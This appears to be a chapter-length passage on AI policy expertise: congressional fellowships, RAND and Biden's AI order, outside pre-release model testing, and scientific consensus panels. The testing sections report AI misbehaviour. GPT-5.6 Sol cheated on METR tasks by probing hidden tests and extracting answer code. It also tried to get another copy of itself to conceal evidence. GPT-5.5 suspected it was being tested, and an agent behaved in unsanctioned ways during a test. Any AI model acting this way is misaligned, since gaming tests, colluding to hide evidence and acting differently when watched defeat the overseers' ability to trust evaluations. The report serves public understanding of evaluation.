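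A dozen fellows cost little compared with ordinary lobbying. Lazzaro put the 2022 federal lobbying bill of five big technology companies (Microsoft, Meta, Google, Apple and Amazon) at almost $69 million. Fellows also have more direct access than lobbyists, who have to ask for meetings, because fellows work in the senator's office and may write the senator's questions.

Lazzaro also wrote that the IPA lets non-profits pay fellows on Capitol Hill. The IPA regulation covers executive agencies, the courts and bodies such as the Library of Congress and the Congressional Budget Office, but it doesn't list the offices of individual members of Congress. Congress has its own rules for fellows with outside pay, so reforming the IPA would probably not affect the most controversial placements.

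The Horizon dispute had a precedent in March 2022, when Politico reported that Schmidt was using the IPA to fund his associates' placements in the White House science office. Schmidt, a vocal critic of the government's lack of expertise, was therefore also funding experts to work there.

### RAND and the executive order

Politico's second article, in December 2023, was about RAND's help in writing President Biden's executive order on AI, signed on 30 October. The order's fourth section required companies developing the most powerful models to report on their training and the results of safety tests. The Washington Examiner reports that Jason Matheny, CSET's founding director and by then RAND's president, told an internal meeting in October that RAND's analyses had informed "a key executive action" expected from the White House the following week.

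Cruz collected the allegations in a September 2024 letter to Matheny, which the Senate Commerce Committee (2024) published. Politico had reported that Jeff Alstott, a senior information scientist at RAND, and colleagues gave the White House "substantial" written drafts, particularly for the order's fourth section. Cruz added that the order contained all six recommendations Alstott had made to a Senate subcommittee six weeks before Biden signed it. Open Philanthropy had given RAND $16 million in 2023 for work on AI risks, including its fellowships.

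RAND's spokesman said it had provided initial recommendations for some provisions of Biden's executive order. In DailyAI's *AI think-tank RAND played a key role in drafting Biden's Executive Order* (2023), he defended the practice by saying that RAND exists to research important subjects and share its findings. Governments routinely ask think tanks for drafts, and RAND has done such work for American governments since the 1940s. The objection is that the public learned about RAND's role from a journalist, after the order was in force.

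Cruz wrongly called Open Philanthropy the charitable arm of the AI companies. Its funds came mainly from Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna. He also wrongly described Matheny as a current trustee of the Anthropic body on which Christiano had served. Matheny had resigned in December 2023 to avoid conflicts with RAND's policy work. But he was still a trustee in October 2023, when RAND was helping the White House with an order that would regulate Anthropic. Neither RAND's research nor his resignation removes that conflict of interest, though the conflict doesn't show that the order favoured Anthropic.

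In April 2024, two RAND researchers warned that a new president could overturn Biden's 2023 executive order on AI. Trump revoked it on his first day back in office in January 2025.

### What changed in the rules

Cruz opened a wider inquiry in July 2024, writing to the Federal Trade Commission, the National Science Foundation and the departments of commerce and transportation. Axios' *Scoop* (2024) reported that he asked about anyone they had brought in through the IPA to carry out Biden's order. He was suspicious because the White House had announced that agencies had finished all the actions due within 180 days after hiring only 150 people into AI posts. The Senate Commerce Committee's announcement of the inquiry, *Sen. Cruz Opens Investigation into Big Tech Funding Salaries of Biden Admin*, describes the IPA as a way for agencies to get free staff and avoid oversight.

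The numbers don't prove that outsiders did the work, because agencies could also have paused other projects or given existing employees more to do, as Cruz acknowledged in his letter. But he was right that nobody could easily check. GAO had found in 2022 that the Office of Personnel Management, which oversees federal employment, did not know how often agencies used IPA postings. GAO recommended that the office collect complete figures. The office refused, partly because this would burden agencies, and had not changed its position by May 2024.

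The IPA regulation did not change in response to the dispute. As of June 2026, its most recent amendment was a 2012 change to the definitions. In July 2022, more than a year before Politico's articles, the personnel office had clarified that someone on a posting may assign work to federal employees and set deadlines, but may not rate their performance or discipline them.

In December 2025, the Department of Energy's *PF 2026-13 Contractor Intergovernmental Personnel Act (IPA) and Detail Assignments Approval* updated how the department's laboratories must seek the energy secretary's approval for certain postings of contractor staff. The department said it wanted better oversight and transparency, but did not indicate that the AI dispute had prompted the change.

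In November 2024 Cruz also asked the Justice Department whether GovAI should have registered under a law on foreign influence. His reasons were that GovAI is British, had commented on American AI policy and had lobbied officials, according to the Senate Commerce Committee's *Cruz Calls Out Potentially Illegal Foreign Influence on U.S. AI Policy*. FedScoop reported that one of his examples was a San Francisco conference GovAI had planned with the British government's institute. Registration would not have stopped GovAI from training researchers or publishing papers, but it might have made American officials less willing to meet its researchers.

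### Whether placements change decisions

RAND's part in the executive order is the best-documented case of influence. Its president acknowledged contributing, and readers can compare Alstott's testimony with the order line by line. But the overlap doesn't show who persuaded whom. White House officials may already have wanted the same measures, or both sides may have taken them from earlier papers. RAND's staff were also advising from outside government, so the drafting didn't depend on a placement.

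People also moved between these institutions and the government through ordinary appointments. Matheny worked in the Biden White House before he went to RAND. Ben Buchanan, who had co-written CSET's study of disinformation, became a White House adviser on AI. The Washington Examiner's *Documents show how a tech-connected nonprofit shaped Biden-era AI policy* concedes that such ties do not mean the think tank or its donors dictated the two men's views.

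Much of the remaining evidence is testimony. *Techies Wanted*, an essay that encourages technical people to work on AI policy, repeats a second-hand story about an influential policymaker who had not known that fine-tuning a model takes only a small fraction of the computing power needed to train it. After learning this, the policymaker reportedly came to favour limits on releasing some models openly. A technical adviser could explain this fact in five minutes, but the essay doesn't name the policymaker or specify whether the person who explained it was a fellow, a lobbyist or a friend.

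Collins gave a fuller account in an interview with the career-advice organisation 80,000 Hours (Wiblin and Harris, 2023, *Tantum Collins on what he's learned as an AI policy insider*). He said that people in government and people in technology use language so differently that getting them to talk more is a first step. Before he joined the White House science office, he thought the Department of Energy mostly dealt with things like wind farms. He found out that its responsibility for nuclear security gives it a very large budget and a good deal of authority over national security.

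Collins also advised technical people to connect their ideas to what officials already worry about. Someone who wants more work on AI safety could argue, for instance, that leading the field would bring a country scientific prestige in its competition with China. He admitted that this means being willing to "cheapen yourself a little bit". An adviser who does this well may persuade officials for reasons that have little to do with the technical evidence.

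Data on fellows' careers is easier to collect than evidence of their effect on policy decisions. Founders Pledge's *Horizon Institute for Public Service* reports that every fellow who had completed the programme stayed in policy or public service afterwards. Few training schemes could match that rate. But people apply to Horizon because they want such careers, and many would probably have found another way in. The figure also doesn't show whether any bill was better written because a fellow worked on it.

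Horizon could learn more about whether fellows make a difference by comparing offices that got one with similar offices that asked for one but didn't get one. If fellows help, the offices that got one should write bills with fewer technical mistakes or ask more precise questions at hearings. The comparison would be imperfect because fellows help choose where they work and may prefer offices that are already good at the subject.

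### Few routes outside the richest countries

These programmes depend on a donor or treasury that can pay a technical salary for months or years, and on researchers willing to take less than a company would pay. Both are scarce in most of the world. *The Global Majority in International AI Governance* (Okolo and Raji, 2026) describes how companies in richer countries attract researchers with higher salaries and better resources, which leaves the researchers' home countries with fewer people to hire. The United States attracts the largest share of elite AI researchers. A ministry in Nigeria or Kenya therefore has to compete for researchers with companies abroad as well as at home.

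Okolo and Raji count about 13 of the African Union's 55 members that had AI strategies or draft policies by July 2025. The Union consulted dozens of experts from across the continent for its own strategy. Such consultation costs much less than a fellowship, but the experts' involvement ends before officials have to turn a strategy into law.

Four consolidated AI bills passed their second reading in Nigeria's House of Representatives in December 2024. One of them requires risk assessments but, unlike the European Union's AI Act, doesn't sort systems by level of risk. Okolo and Raji judge that it also lacks the technical specifications needed to put its ethical principles into practice. In Washington, Congress could bring in a donor-funded fellow to write such specifications.

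## 2022 to 2026: outside testing of models before release

A technical adviser in a ministry can't check a company's safety claims without access to the model. Beth Barnes left OpenAI in the summer of 2022, partly because she thought a neutral organisation should be developing tests for dangerous abilities. She set up a team inside the Alignment Research Center (ARC), and in December 2023 it became independent as METR, according to TIME.

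### GPT-4 and the word "audit"

Barnes's team first tested whether a model could spread across the internet by earning money, acquiring computing power and making more copies of itself. They gave each model every advantage they could, including the best prompts they could find, useful tools and extra training on relevant tasks. If a model still came nowhere near succeeding, they could be fairly confident that neither it nor a slightly stronger model would succeed after release. Barnes expected this confidence to shrink as models improved.

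ARC's test of GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023, fell short of that method. OpenAI gave ARC several early versions but no way to fine-tune them, and ARC never had the version released to the public. That version could handle longer texts and was better at solving problems, and weakness in both areas had limited the early versions. OpenAI acknowledged these gaps in its system card, the report on a model's tests that a company publishes at release. OpenAI wrote that ARC would have to test the final version and do its own fine-tuning before anyone could judge the risk reliably.

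METR later wrote that people should not think it had "audited" GPT-4 or Anthropic's Claude, and described the two tests as informal pilots or research collaborations. Because of non-disclosure agreements, its staff had neither the right nor the responsibility to tell outsiders what they found, and nobody formally expected the results to affect the decision to release. METR's correction is more believable because it could have gained standing by letting people think of it as an auditor.

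Company and policy researchers wrote the 2023 paper *Model Evaluation for Extreme Risks* together. By early 2024, OpenAI and Anthropic had both published plans to verify that their systems were safe before deploying them, and President Biden's executive order also relied on test results. But METR's policy director, Chris Painter, told TIME, "The evals are not ready." Elham Tabassi, the chief technology officer of the US AI Safety Institute, also said that the field did not yet have a systematic way to evaluate models.

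### The joint government tests of 2024

The American and British AI Safety Institutes tested an upgraded version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet before its release on 22 October 2024, and published the results four weeks later. It was the first time the two had shared results from parallel tests of an unreleased model, according to MLex's *US and UK AI Safety Institutes’ first 'joint' test results* (2024). Each institute ran its own tests, and they compared methods and findings.

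During a limited period of access, US AISI and UK AISI (2024) tested the model on biology, hacking, and software and AI development, and tested the strength of its safeguards. Staff first ran the tests on practice tasks and read the results by hand, looking for faults in the set-up that made the model seem weaker than it was. They then corrected the prompts and the test environment, ran the full set of tests, and gave Anthropic their initial findings before the release.

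A language model only produces text, so the testers built a program that let it act. At each step, the program sent the model a description of the task, a list of tools and a record of everything so far. The model replied with a command, which the program ran in a sealed-off computer environment before adding the result to the record. The tools included a command line, a Python interpreter and a file editor. For hacking tasks, they also included software for taking apart compiled programs.

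How testers set up a model affects its score. In December 2024, the US and UK AI Safety Institutes reported on an early version of OpenAI's o1 that had trouble calling tools and formatting its answers. They rewrote prompts and added simple ways for the model to recover from errors, but warned that a version better suited to tools might score higher (US AISI and UK AISI, 2024). The early version also lacked some of the safeguards planned for the public one.

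The American institute tested o1 on 40 hacking puzzles from public competitions, with ten attempts at each. The model solved 45% of them at least once, compared with 35% for the best of the older models. The standard error on the 45% is about eight percentage points by the institutes' formula, so the lead is suggestive at best, though the comparison is somewhat firmer because both models faced the same puzzles. The British institute used 47 different challenges, 32 of them private, and found no such lead. On the challenges it rated suitable for a technical non-expert, o1 solved 79% and the best older model 90%. At the next level of difficulty, both solved 46%.

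Specialists from the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency and the National Security Agency also read transcripts of the models' attempts and commented on how realistic the puzzles were. Machine learning researchers can build the test and count the successes, but they need people who know real attacks to judge how much those successes matter.

The British institute did not publish its findings on biology for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The American institute reported that, with software tools, the model beat human experts on questions about DNA and protein sequences. Without tools, it did significantly worse than experts in every category except reading data tables. The Center for AI Policy, an advocacy group, wrote in *Bio Risks and Broken Guardrails* that the results on biology and safeguards raised "alarming questions about the state of AI safety". The institutes had warned readers not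 to treat the results as a sign that the model was or wasn't safe to release. Their caution was justified, because multiple-choice questions about sequences don't show whether someone could make a pathogen. But Anthropic had to decide whether to release the model, and the institutes had given no opinion on that.

Both institutes also spent far less on running the models than they would have paid a person to do the tasks, so the scores may understate what a determined user could achieve.

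Governments also tried to share the work of testing with each other and with companies. Between October and November 2024, US AISI, UK AISI and Singapore AISI tested Meta's Llama 3.1 405B together, with experts meeting weekly. Their aim was to learn how to run a joint test, so they used some benchmarks on which models probably already scored near the maximum. In February 2025 Scale AI, which sells data and testing services to AI developers, announced an agreement to design tests with US AISI. A developer could take the tests once, at Scale, and choose whether to share the results with institutes around the world. Scale said this would save governments from building costly facilities, though it would also have meant that a commercial supplier, rather than the government, ran the tests.

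### One test in 2026, from agreement to report

METR's test of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026 began with a standard non-disclosure agreement. OpenAI gave METR access through an interface to the final version of the model and a "railfree" version. It also let METR read the model's raw chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before answering. METR received a guide to setting up Codex, OpenAI's coding tool, and updated answers to a questionnaire it had used for its Frontier Risk Report. Of these arrangements, the GPT-4 system card's description of ARC's access had mentioned only early access to the model.

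METR planned to measure the model's 50% time horizon, which is the length of task the model is likely to complete half the time. Task length is measured by how long a skilled person would need. Testers give the model many software tasks of different lengths and fit a curve to its success rate by task length. The horizon is the length at which the curve crosses 50%.

GPT-5.6 Sol cheated more often than any public model METR had tested with its standard agent software. In some tasks it used early submissions to reveal information about hidden tests, and in one it extracted source code that contained the expected answer. METR noted that prompts and task wording can affect how often a model cheats. METR then had to decide how to score the cheating.

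| How METR scores an attempt with cheating | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval | At least 40 hours? |
|---|---|---|---|
| As a failure (METR's standard method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours | No |
| Leaves it out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours | Yes |
| As a success | Over 270 hours | None given | Yes |

Suppose a law required government approval to release any model with a time horizon of at least 40 hours, a normal working week. OpenAI could release this model without approval if its time horizon were measured with METR's standard method, but not if it were measured with either of the other methods.

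The law would also have to specify how to treat uncertainty. A regulator who stopped a model only when the whole interval was above 40 hours would allow this one under either of the first two counts. A regulator who stopped a model unless the whole interval was below 40 hours would stop this one under all three, though the first interval only just reaches the limit. The second interval runs from less than two working days to more than five working years, which is too wide to support any rule.

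METR did not consider any of the three numbers a robust measurement, and each way of counting has a problem. Scoring cheating as failure makes sense if the aim is to record what the model has shown it can do, but a model that cheated might also have been able to solve the task honestly. Scoring it as success gives the model credit for a skill the task was not meant to measure. Excluding the cheating attempts left METR with no data for several of the long tasks that would have been most informative.

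Cheating had made less difference in an earlier test of GPT-5.4 than it did for GPT-5.6 Sol, where the highest estimate was more than 20 times the lowest. OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) cites METR's work on GPT-5.4, in which the estimate fell from about 13 hours to about six after human reviewers removed successes achieved by cheating.

METR still judged that the model would not fully automate AI research and did not meet the "Critical" threshold for self-improvement in OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, the company's rules on dangerous capabilities. It relied on the long-term trend in AI progress and on other benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared, so the judgement may well be correct but was not fully independent of the company.

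OpenAI also told METR about internal incidents of misbehaviour, including the model's attempts to get another copy of itself to conceal evidence of misbehaviour. METR found it reassuring that OpenAI had noticed and reported these incidents, since this suggested that it would also notice worse ones. METR added that it might worry more if a future model misbehaved much less, because the model could have learned to avoid detection. This reasoning is plausible, but it makes it hard for policymakers to tell whether a rise or fall in misbehaviour is good news. METR thinks that settling the matter requires deep access to a company's internal systems, which is one argument for giving evaluators the same access as employees.

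OpenAI's communications and legal teams had to approve METR's text before publication. METR says it had an informal understanding with OpenAI that they would check only for confidential material. It also says it did not change any conclusions or its tone because of their review. But OpenAI had the legal right to block any conclusion about risk that depended on non-public information. METR therefore told readers not to treat the evaluation as formal oversight, and it had given a similar warning with GPT-4.

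### Three levels of access

The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI asks the companies that sign it to give outside evaluators "appropriate" access, but it doesn't say what that means in practice. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) proposes three levels of access and matches them to standards mentioned in the code. Each level sets out the access to the model, information about it and time that evaluators get. The scheme builds on structured access, which Shevlane proposed in 2022.

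| Level | Access to the model | Information | Standard in the code | What a tester can conclude |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AL1 | Black-box: prompts and outputs, including written reasoning and versions with fewer safeguards | Topics in the training data, known safeguards, brief statements about internal tests | "Best practice" | Some dangers are present. Finding none gives only basic assurance |
| AL2 | Grey-box: also fine-tuning and the probability of each piece of output | Detailed test methods and deployment settings | "State of the art" | A better estimate of what the model can do and where its safeguards are weak |
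| AL3 | White-box: also the model's internal calculations | Breakdown of the training data, full internal test reports | "More innovative" | Probably the most accurate estimate of the model's limits, with a check on the company's own results |

The probabilities in AL2 matter because some behaviour is rare. If a model gives a dangerous answer once in a thousand attempts, a tester who asks 100 times will miss it about nine times out of ten. If the answer is short, a tester who can see the probabilities can read the chance of that answer directly. Fine-tuning helps bring out abilities that the model has but doesn't normally show. ARC didn't have fine-tuning access in the GPT-4 test, and METR's list of what it received for GPT-5.6 Sol doesn't include it either.

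Even with black-box access, testers can learn more than a score if they can read the model's reasoning. Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, put GPT-5.5 in situations where a high score might lead its developers to remove knowledge from it or block its release. According to OpenAI's playbook, the model still answered correctly, so there was little sign that it was hiding its abilities. But when Apollo read the reasoning, it found moderate or stronger signs that the model suspected a test in 52% of samples, and in none of the comparison samples.

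Charnock and colleagues don't think companies can make up for withholding one kind of access by giving more of another. A tester who knows everything about the training data may still be unable to find a hidden backdoor without seeing inside the model, and extra information is of little use to a tester who has no time to read it.

The code treats at least 20 business days as appropriate for most evaluations, so Charnock and colleagues require that much time even at their lowest level, AL1. Actual tests have often been much shorter. Apollo and the British institute had less than a week with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5, which would be too short for AL1 regardless of what the testers could see.

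Charnock and colleagues say that AL2 is "clearly within reach" for companies. They point out that OpenAI once offered fine-tuning and output probabilities, and that OpenAI and Anthropic have given the British and American institutes detailed information about safeguards. These separate examples don't show that any company has provided the whole of AL2 for a single test. No outside evaluator had tried white-box access on a closed model. Companies also have reasonable objections. A tester may be able to use output probabilities to work out parts of a model's design, and supervising a long test takes staff time. A company may also change the model during the 20 days, so that the tester's report covers a version that nobody will use.

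### GPT-5.5's final safeguards

A late change of this kind went unverified in April 2026. Britain's AI Security Institute had tested the safeguards meant to stop people using GPT-5.5 for malicious hacking. Its experts found a serious weakness in six hours, and OpenAI updated the safeguards. Because of what the institute called a configuration issue, it could not verify that the final version worked, according to Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*. The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests* attributes the issue to the deployed version of the model. Neither article says who was at fault.

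OpenAI released the model to the public anyway. It said its own campaigns with outside testers had confirmed that the final safeguards blocked every verified serious attack. Shakeel Hashim objected in Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026) that the public had only OpenAI's word for this, and that no developer should decide whether such a model is safe to release. He accepted that the new safeguards might be good enough, and that OpenAI also monitored requests and banned suspicious accounts.

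Hashim's objection is convincing on the available evidence. The institute's test was useful because it found a fault that OpenAI then tried to fix. But a test of the old safeguards is no evidence that the new ones work, and OpenAI had no duty to wait for a second test. Requiring the institute to test the final configuration would close this gap and delay release by a few days. It would not cover later changes, since companies can adjust safeguards at any time after release and an institute could not test every adjustment.

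### OpenAI's principles and the testers' complaints

OpenAI set out its approach to outside testing in *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025). It offers to pay all its outside assessors, though some decline, and says payment never depends on the result. It gives assessors deeper access, such as to a model that answers harmful requests, when it considers this necessary. Assessors sign non-disclosure agreements, and OpenAI reviews and approves what they publish, to protect confidential information and check facts.

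It also described a form of review in which outsiders assess a company's tests instead of running their own. Before releasing gpt-oss, a model that anyone can download, OpenAI fine-tuned it to see how dangerous a malicious user could make it. Few organisations outside the big companies could afford to repeat this, so OpenAI shared its methods and results with outside assessors over several weeks. It changed the final procedure after their comments, and published which recommendations it had adopted and why it had rejected others. This is a promising way for a policy institution without much computing power to contribute, although the company still produces all the data.

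OpenAI has also published extracts from its contracts, which most companies have not done. In one extract, confidential information includes the outputs of unreleased models, the assessor's own work and the terms of the agreement. Assessors must get OpenAI's written approval before publishing research, and the clause does not specify the grounds on which OpenAI may refuse. OpenAI's 2025 post mentions only confidentiality and accuracy, but an assessor in a dispute would have to rely on the contract. In 2019, OpenAI's agreements with its GPT-2 partners had allowed it to refuse only for safety reasons.

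SecureBio, a non-profit that tests models' knowledge of biology and has worked with OpenAI, publishes its terms for working with developers. It keeps control of its analysis and text. Developers see a report in advance and can identify confidential business information for removal, but they cannot remove a result because it is unfavourable. SecureBio tells readers if a redaction materially affects its conclusions. It also keeps some of its questions entirely private so that companies cannot prepare their models for them. These rules are a good example for other testers, but they depend on companies agreeing to them.

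Testers complain most about having too little time. According to NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026), SecureBio disclosed that OpenAI had agreed to give it five business days to test GPT-6 Astra, but it received four and had to reduce the scope of the work. The disclosure followed AEF-1, a voluntary standard from a group of evaluators, which notes that an independent evaluation often needs at least 20 business days. Dave Kasten of Palisade Research, another testing organisation, said that outsiders often get only 10 to 14 days' notice before a public release. OpenAI's 2025 principles don't promise a minimum amount of time.

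In its 2026 playbook on test quality, OpenAI asks evaluators to state whether they are measuring the most a model can do, comparing models or testing safeguards, because each purpose needs a different set-up. In one of the British institute's hacking tests, raising the limit on text a model could process from 10 million to 100 million tokens (short pieces of text) improved performance by up to 59%, and performance was still improving at the higher limit. A report that left out the limit could make the model look far less capable than it is. OpenAI also wants evaluators to look for cheating, refusals, faulty tasks, deliberate underperformance and answers the model had already seen in training.

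This is good scientific advice, but much of it takes longer than four days. It also gives OpenAI some influence over the set-up, because it calls for evaluators of OpenAI's models to run at least one baseline test through Codex, the company's own tool. Using Codex makes sense for measuring what OpenAI's customers can do. It would be less fair as the common set-up for comparing companies, which the playbook also suggests, because it may suit OpenAI's models best. The British and American institutes had warned of the same problem in 2024, when they adapted their software mainly to Claude.

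Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who runs the non-profit AI Futures Project, told NPR that the companies "have all the bargaining power". If a tester insists on more time or the right to publish, a company can give access to a less demanding tester instead. METR has disclosed that its work with unreleased models and its free use of companies' products give it an incentive to keep relations "cordial". Kokotajlo wants laws that require outside evaluations and specify how extensive they must be. In September 2026 six technology companies promised the White House to work with an independent auditor or evaluator, but the promise is voluntary.

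A legal duty would help with time and access, but not with the weakness of the tests. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research, a non-profit that studies the risk of losing control of AI, told NPR that it is very hard to know whether results hold outside the situations tested. He also thought there was fairly strong evidence that current models don't cheat in pursuit of long-term goals, a useful finding that may not apply to the next model. A law that specified a testing method in detail could soon require testers to use an outdated one. It would be safer for the law to set the conditions for testing, such as a minimum period, access to the final version and a right to publish unfavourable findings, and let specialists revise the methods.

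Testing has become riskier as models have become able to act on their own. The AI Security Institute has reported unsanctioned behaviour by an AI agent during a routine hacking test, and on 1 October 2026 it described changes it had made to the security of its evaluations. OpenAI said in August that it would recommend security controls to outside testers of Astra for the more dangerous work. Such controls require money and specialist staff, so they may push out smaller non-profits and leave governments with fewer independent testers to consult.

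## 2023 to 2026: scientific panels and consensus reports

Governments can learn little from tests of a single model about where the technology is heading or how far researchers agree about its dangers. If a minister relies on one expert, political opponents can cite another who disagrees. In November 2023, the governments at the AI safety summit at Bletchley Park, in England, backed a joint report on what the science supports. Britain commissioned Yoshua Bengio, the Montreal computer scientist who was already advising its Taskforce, to lead it. An interim version came out in May 2024, followed by the first full *International AI Safety Report* in January 2025 and the second in February 2026.

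### How the International AI Safety Report is made

The UK government's *International Scientific Report on Advanced AI Safety* (2024) sets out rules that give most of the power to the chair, Yoshua Bengio. He decides the report's scope, picks its writers and has the final say over the text. The writers summarise existing research and run no experiments of their own. Bengio may not recommend policies, which makes it easier for governments that disagree about regulation to accept the report.

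Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), in *International AI Safety Report 2026*, list a writing team of more than 30 people from universities, think tanks and non-profits such as Apollo Research. None gives a company that trains leading models as an employer. Early drafts go to specialists on each subject, and three groups then review a combined draft:

- an Expert Advisory Panel, whose members governments and international organisations nominate
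- senior advisers, who include the computer scientists Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell and the economist Daron Acemoglu
- companies and civil society groups, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, RAND and GovAI

The writers incorporate comments "where appropriate". A company can point out a mistake but can't insist on a change, so it has less power over the text than the company staff who co-wrote "Frontier AI Regulation" had over that paper.

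Governments nominate the panel's members, who are a mixture of officials, academics and a few people from business (Japan's nominee works for Sony). The panel meets at least twice for each report. Bengio and the secretariat try to bring its members to agreement, but if they fail, he decides, so governments can't insist on their views. A member who still objects can have the objection printed in a footnote or an appendix. The interim version, Bengio's *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI* (2024), has an annex called "Differing views", in which Ireland's nominee objected to the tone. Neither full edition has such an annex. Most disagreement appears in the main text, which describes what different groups of experts believe.

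A government that dislikes the report can also withhold its support. The first edition's panel included an official from the US Department of Commerce, but the United States is not among the 29 countries listed in the second. Bengio confirmed that the United States had commented on earlier versions and then declined to support the final one. It did not say whether it objected to the contents or was simply withdrawing from international agreements. Other governments can no longer cite the report as common ground with the country where most of the leading AI companies are based, though its findings are no less accurate without US support.

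*Where scientists can move the needle on global AI safety collaboration* (2024), from the think tank Chatham House, said that experts had "apparently" developed the interim report by consensus. The rules describe something weaker than consensus, because the chair can overrule the panel. According to its disclaimer, the second edition doesn't necessarily represent the views of any particular writer or adviser, or even of Bengio. A government that cites it is relying on a process in which many qualified people read the drafts and nobody with a commercial or political interest could delete a sentence.

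Britain's role is the weakest part of that process. The UK institute and Mila, Bengio's research institute, jointly host the secretariat, and the Crown owns the copyright. Under the rules, the secretariat advises Bengio on which writers to appoint and coordinates the edits after the panel has commented. Bengio says Britain agreed that the scientists should have complete independence, and there is no sign that it has interfered. But the arrangement was meant to last only until the participating countries agreed on a permanent home for the report.

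### How fast AI will improve by 2030

The interim report recorded wide disagreement among experts about the pace of progress. Some thought a slowdown was by far the most likely outcome, and others thought extremely rapid progress was possible or likely.

Eight months later, the *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, 2025) said that capabilities could advance slowly, rapidly or extremely rapidly, and that both expert opinion and the evidence supported each possibility. There was less dispute about the computing power used to train the largest models, which had been growing about fourfold each year. At that rate, the largest models of 2030 would take about 10,000 times as much as the largest of 2023, which looked feasible though not certain.

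Experts disagreed about how far additional computing power would improve AI models. Some relied on scaling laws, the patterns by which a model gets better at predicting text as developers add computing power and data. These patterns had held across at least a million-fold increase in computing power. Sceptics replied that developers would need new ideas, because models partly memorise their training data and lack common sense or an understanding of the physical world. Researchers can't settle the disagreement with scaling laws, which predict average performance but don't show when a model will acquire a particular ability.

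The writers finished the report on 5 December 2024. Before it was published, OpenAI announced test results for a new model, o3, that were well above those of earlier models in programming, science and abstract reasoning. Bengio added a chair's note admitting that he, like many experts, had until recently thought a breakthrough on one of the reasoning tests was out of reach. He asked readers to bear the new results in mind when reading the risk assessments. The panel's main evidence on the pace of progress was already out of date by the time the report was published. In October 2025, Bengio (2025) conceded in *International AI Safety Report 2025* that a yearly report could not keep up, and began issuing shorter updates between editions.

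For the second edition, his team worked with the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a research and policy body of mostly rich countries. Together they replaced the three speeds with four scenarios for 2030 that they considered plausible.

| Scenario | What AI can do in 2030 | Historical comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Progress stalls | Quickly does some tasks that take people hours, but makes errors and needs a lot of supervision | The speed of passenger aircraft after 1960 |
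| Progress slows | Works as a useful assistant that can use a computer and correct some of its mistakes | The discovery of antibiotics after the 1960s |
| Progress continues | Completes many professional tasks on a computer that take a person a month | The growth of computing power on chips |
| Progress accelerates | Matches or surpasses people in intellectual work and pursues broad goals by itself | DNA sequencing from 2000 to 2020 |

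These descriptions are more useful than "slowly" or "rapidly" because a labour ministry can ask what it would do about software that completes a month of professional work. Only the last scenario clearly resembles transformative AI as Karnofsky defined it.

The second edition also has more measurements. AI agents could complete software tasks that take a professional about 30 minutes in 80% of attempts, and this length had been doubling roughly every seven months. If it was half an hour at the start of 2026 and kept doubling at that rate for 48 months, by the start of 2030 it would be

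0.5 × 2^(48/7) ≈ 58 hours,

or more than a working week. Bengio and colleagues warn that the test tasks are tidier than real work, and that an 80% success rate is too low for many jobs.

Bengio's team did not put probabilities on the four scenarios. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the UN body that many people take as the model for AI panels, uses standard phrases tied to numerical likelihoods. A finance minister deciding how much to spend on retraining workers needs some idea of whether the fourth scenario has a 2% or a 40% chance. The same chapter does report probabilities from a pilot study, in which forecasters estimated the chance that AI would soon advance as much in two years as it did from 2018 to 2024. The median was 20% among specialists in forecasting AI and 8% among generalists with a strong record. The next edition could survey experts in the same way about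 each scenario and print the whole spread of answers, since a single figure would hide a real dispute.

By July 2026, the journalist Maria Ressa, who co-chairs the UN's scientific panel with Bengio, had told reporters that "the pace is not slowing" (The National, *UN warns AI is advancing faster than science and regulation*, 2026). If she is right, the first scenario has become less likely, but her remark doesn't help much in choosing among the other three.

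### The European code and the UN panel

Some expert panels write rules instead of summarising evidence. The European Union's AI Act called for a code of practice to spell out what developers of general-purpose AI have to do. The European AI Office appointed 13 independent experts as chairs and vice-chairs, and nearly 1,000 people from companies, universities, civil society and governments signed up to comment. The chairs circulated three drafts between November 2024 and March 2025 and published the final code in July 2025, two months late. Companies that train models had separate workshops with the chairs, and campaign groups complained that this gave the companies privileged access.

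The European Commission and the member states then accepted the code as adequate. Companies that sign it can use it to show that they comply with the Act. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft signed, xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused. The code affects companies more directly than the *International AI Safety Report* does, which gives them more reason to lobby the code's drafters. The drafters had to settle on requirements even where experts disagreed, although they left some terms vague, including those on access for outside evaluators.

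The UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI resembles Bengio's first project more closely. The General Assembly appointed its 40 members, who come from 37 countries, from a list proposed by the Secretary-General. They serve for three years and must produce a report every year. The panel first met on 3 March 2026 and released a preliminary report on 1 July. Xinhua's *UN scientific panel releases preliminary report on AI governance* (2026) lists seven subjects the report covers, including the economy, human rights, and culture and child safety. Its scope is much broader than that of the second *International AI Safety Report*, from which Bengio's team had dropped bias, privacy, copyright and the environment, partly to avoid duplicating the UN's work.

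The UN's member states argued over how much control of its AI panel to keep. Tony Oweke, who negotiated on AI for a bloc of 134 developing countries, describes the dispute in the Council on Foreign Relations' *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance*. His bloc wanted governments to give the panel some guidance and to have a larger part in nominating its members, while richer countries opposed any channel for government influence. The richer countries largely got their way. The negotiators could not agree on detailed principles, so they passed a vague resolution that did not specify how the panel's rules of procedure would be set.

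Other designs would have given politicians more say. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *UN Independent Scientific Panel on AI Input* (2025) proposed an advisory council that could amend the text by a two-thirds vote, to encourage political support. That majority could have softened a finding that the scientists stood by. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI states in its *Preliminary Report* (2026) that it had full discretion over the contents. Its members describe the text as a "broad consensus" that no member has to endorse in every detail. Ressa said the panel left out findings that lacked broad scientific agreement.

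| Body | Who chooses the members | Can governments change the text? | What happens to the result |
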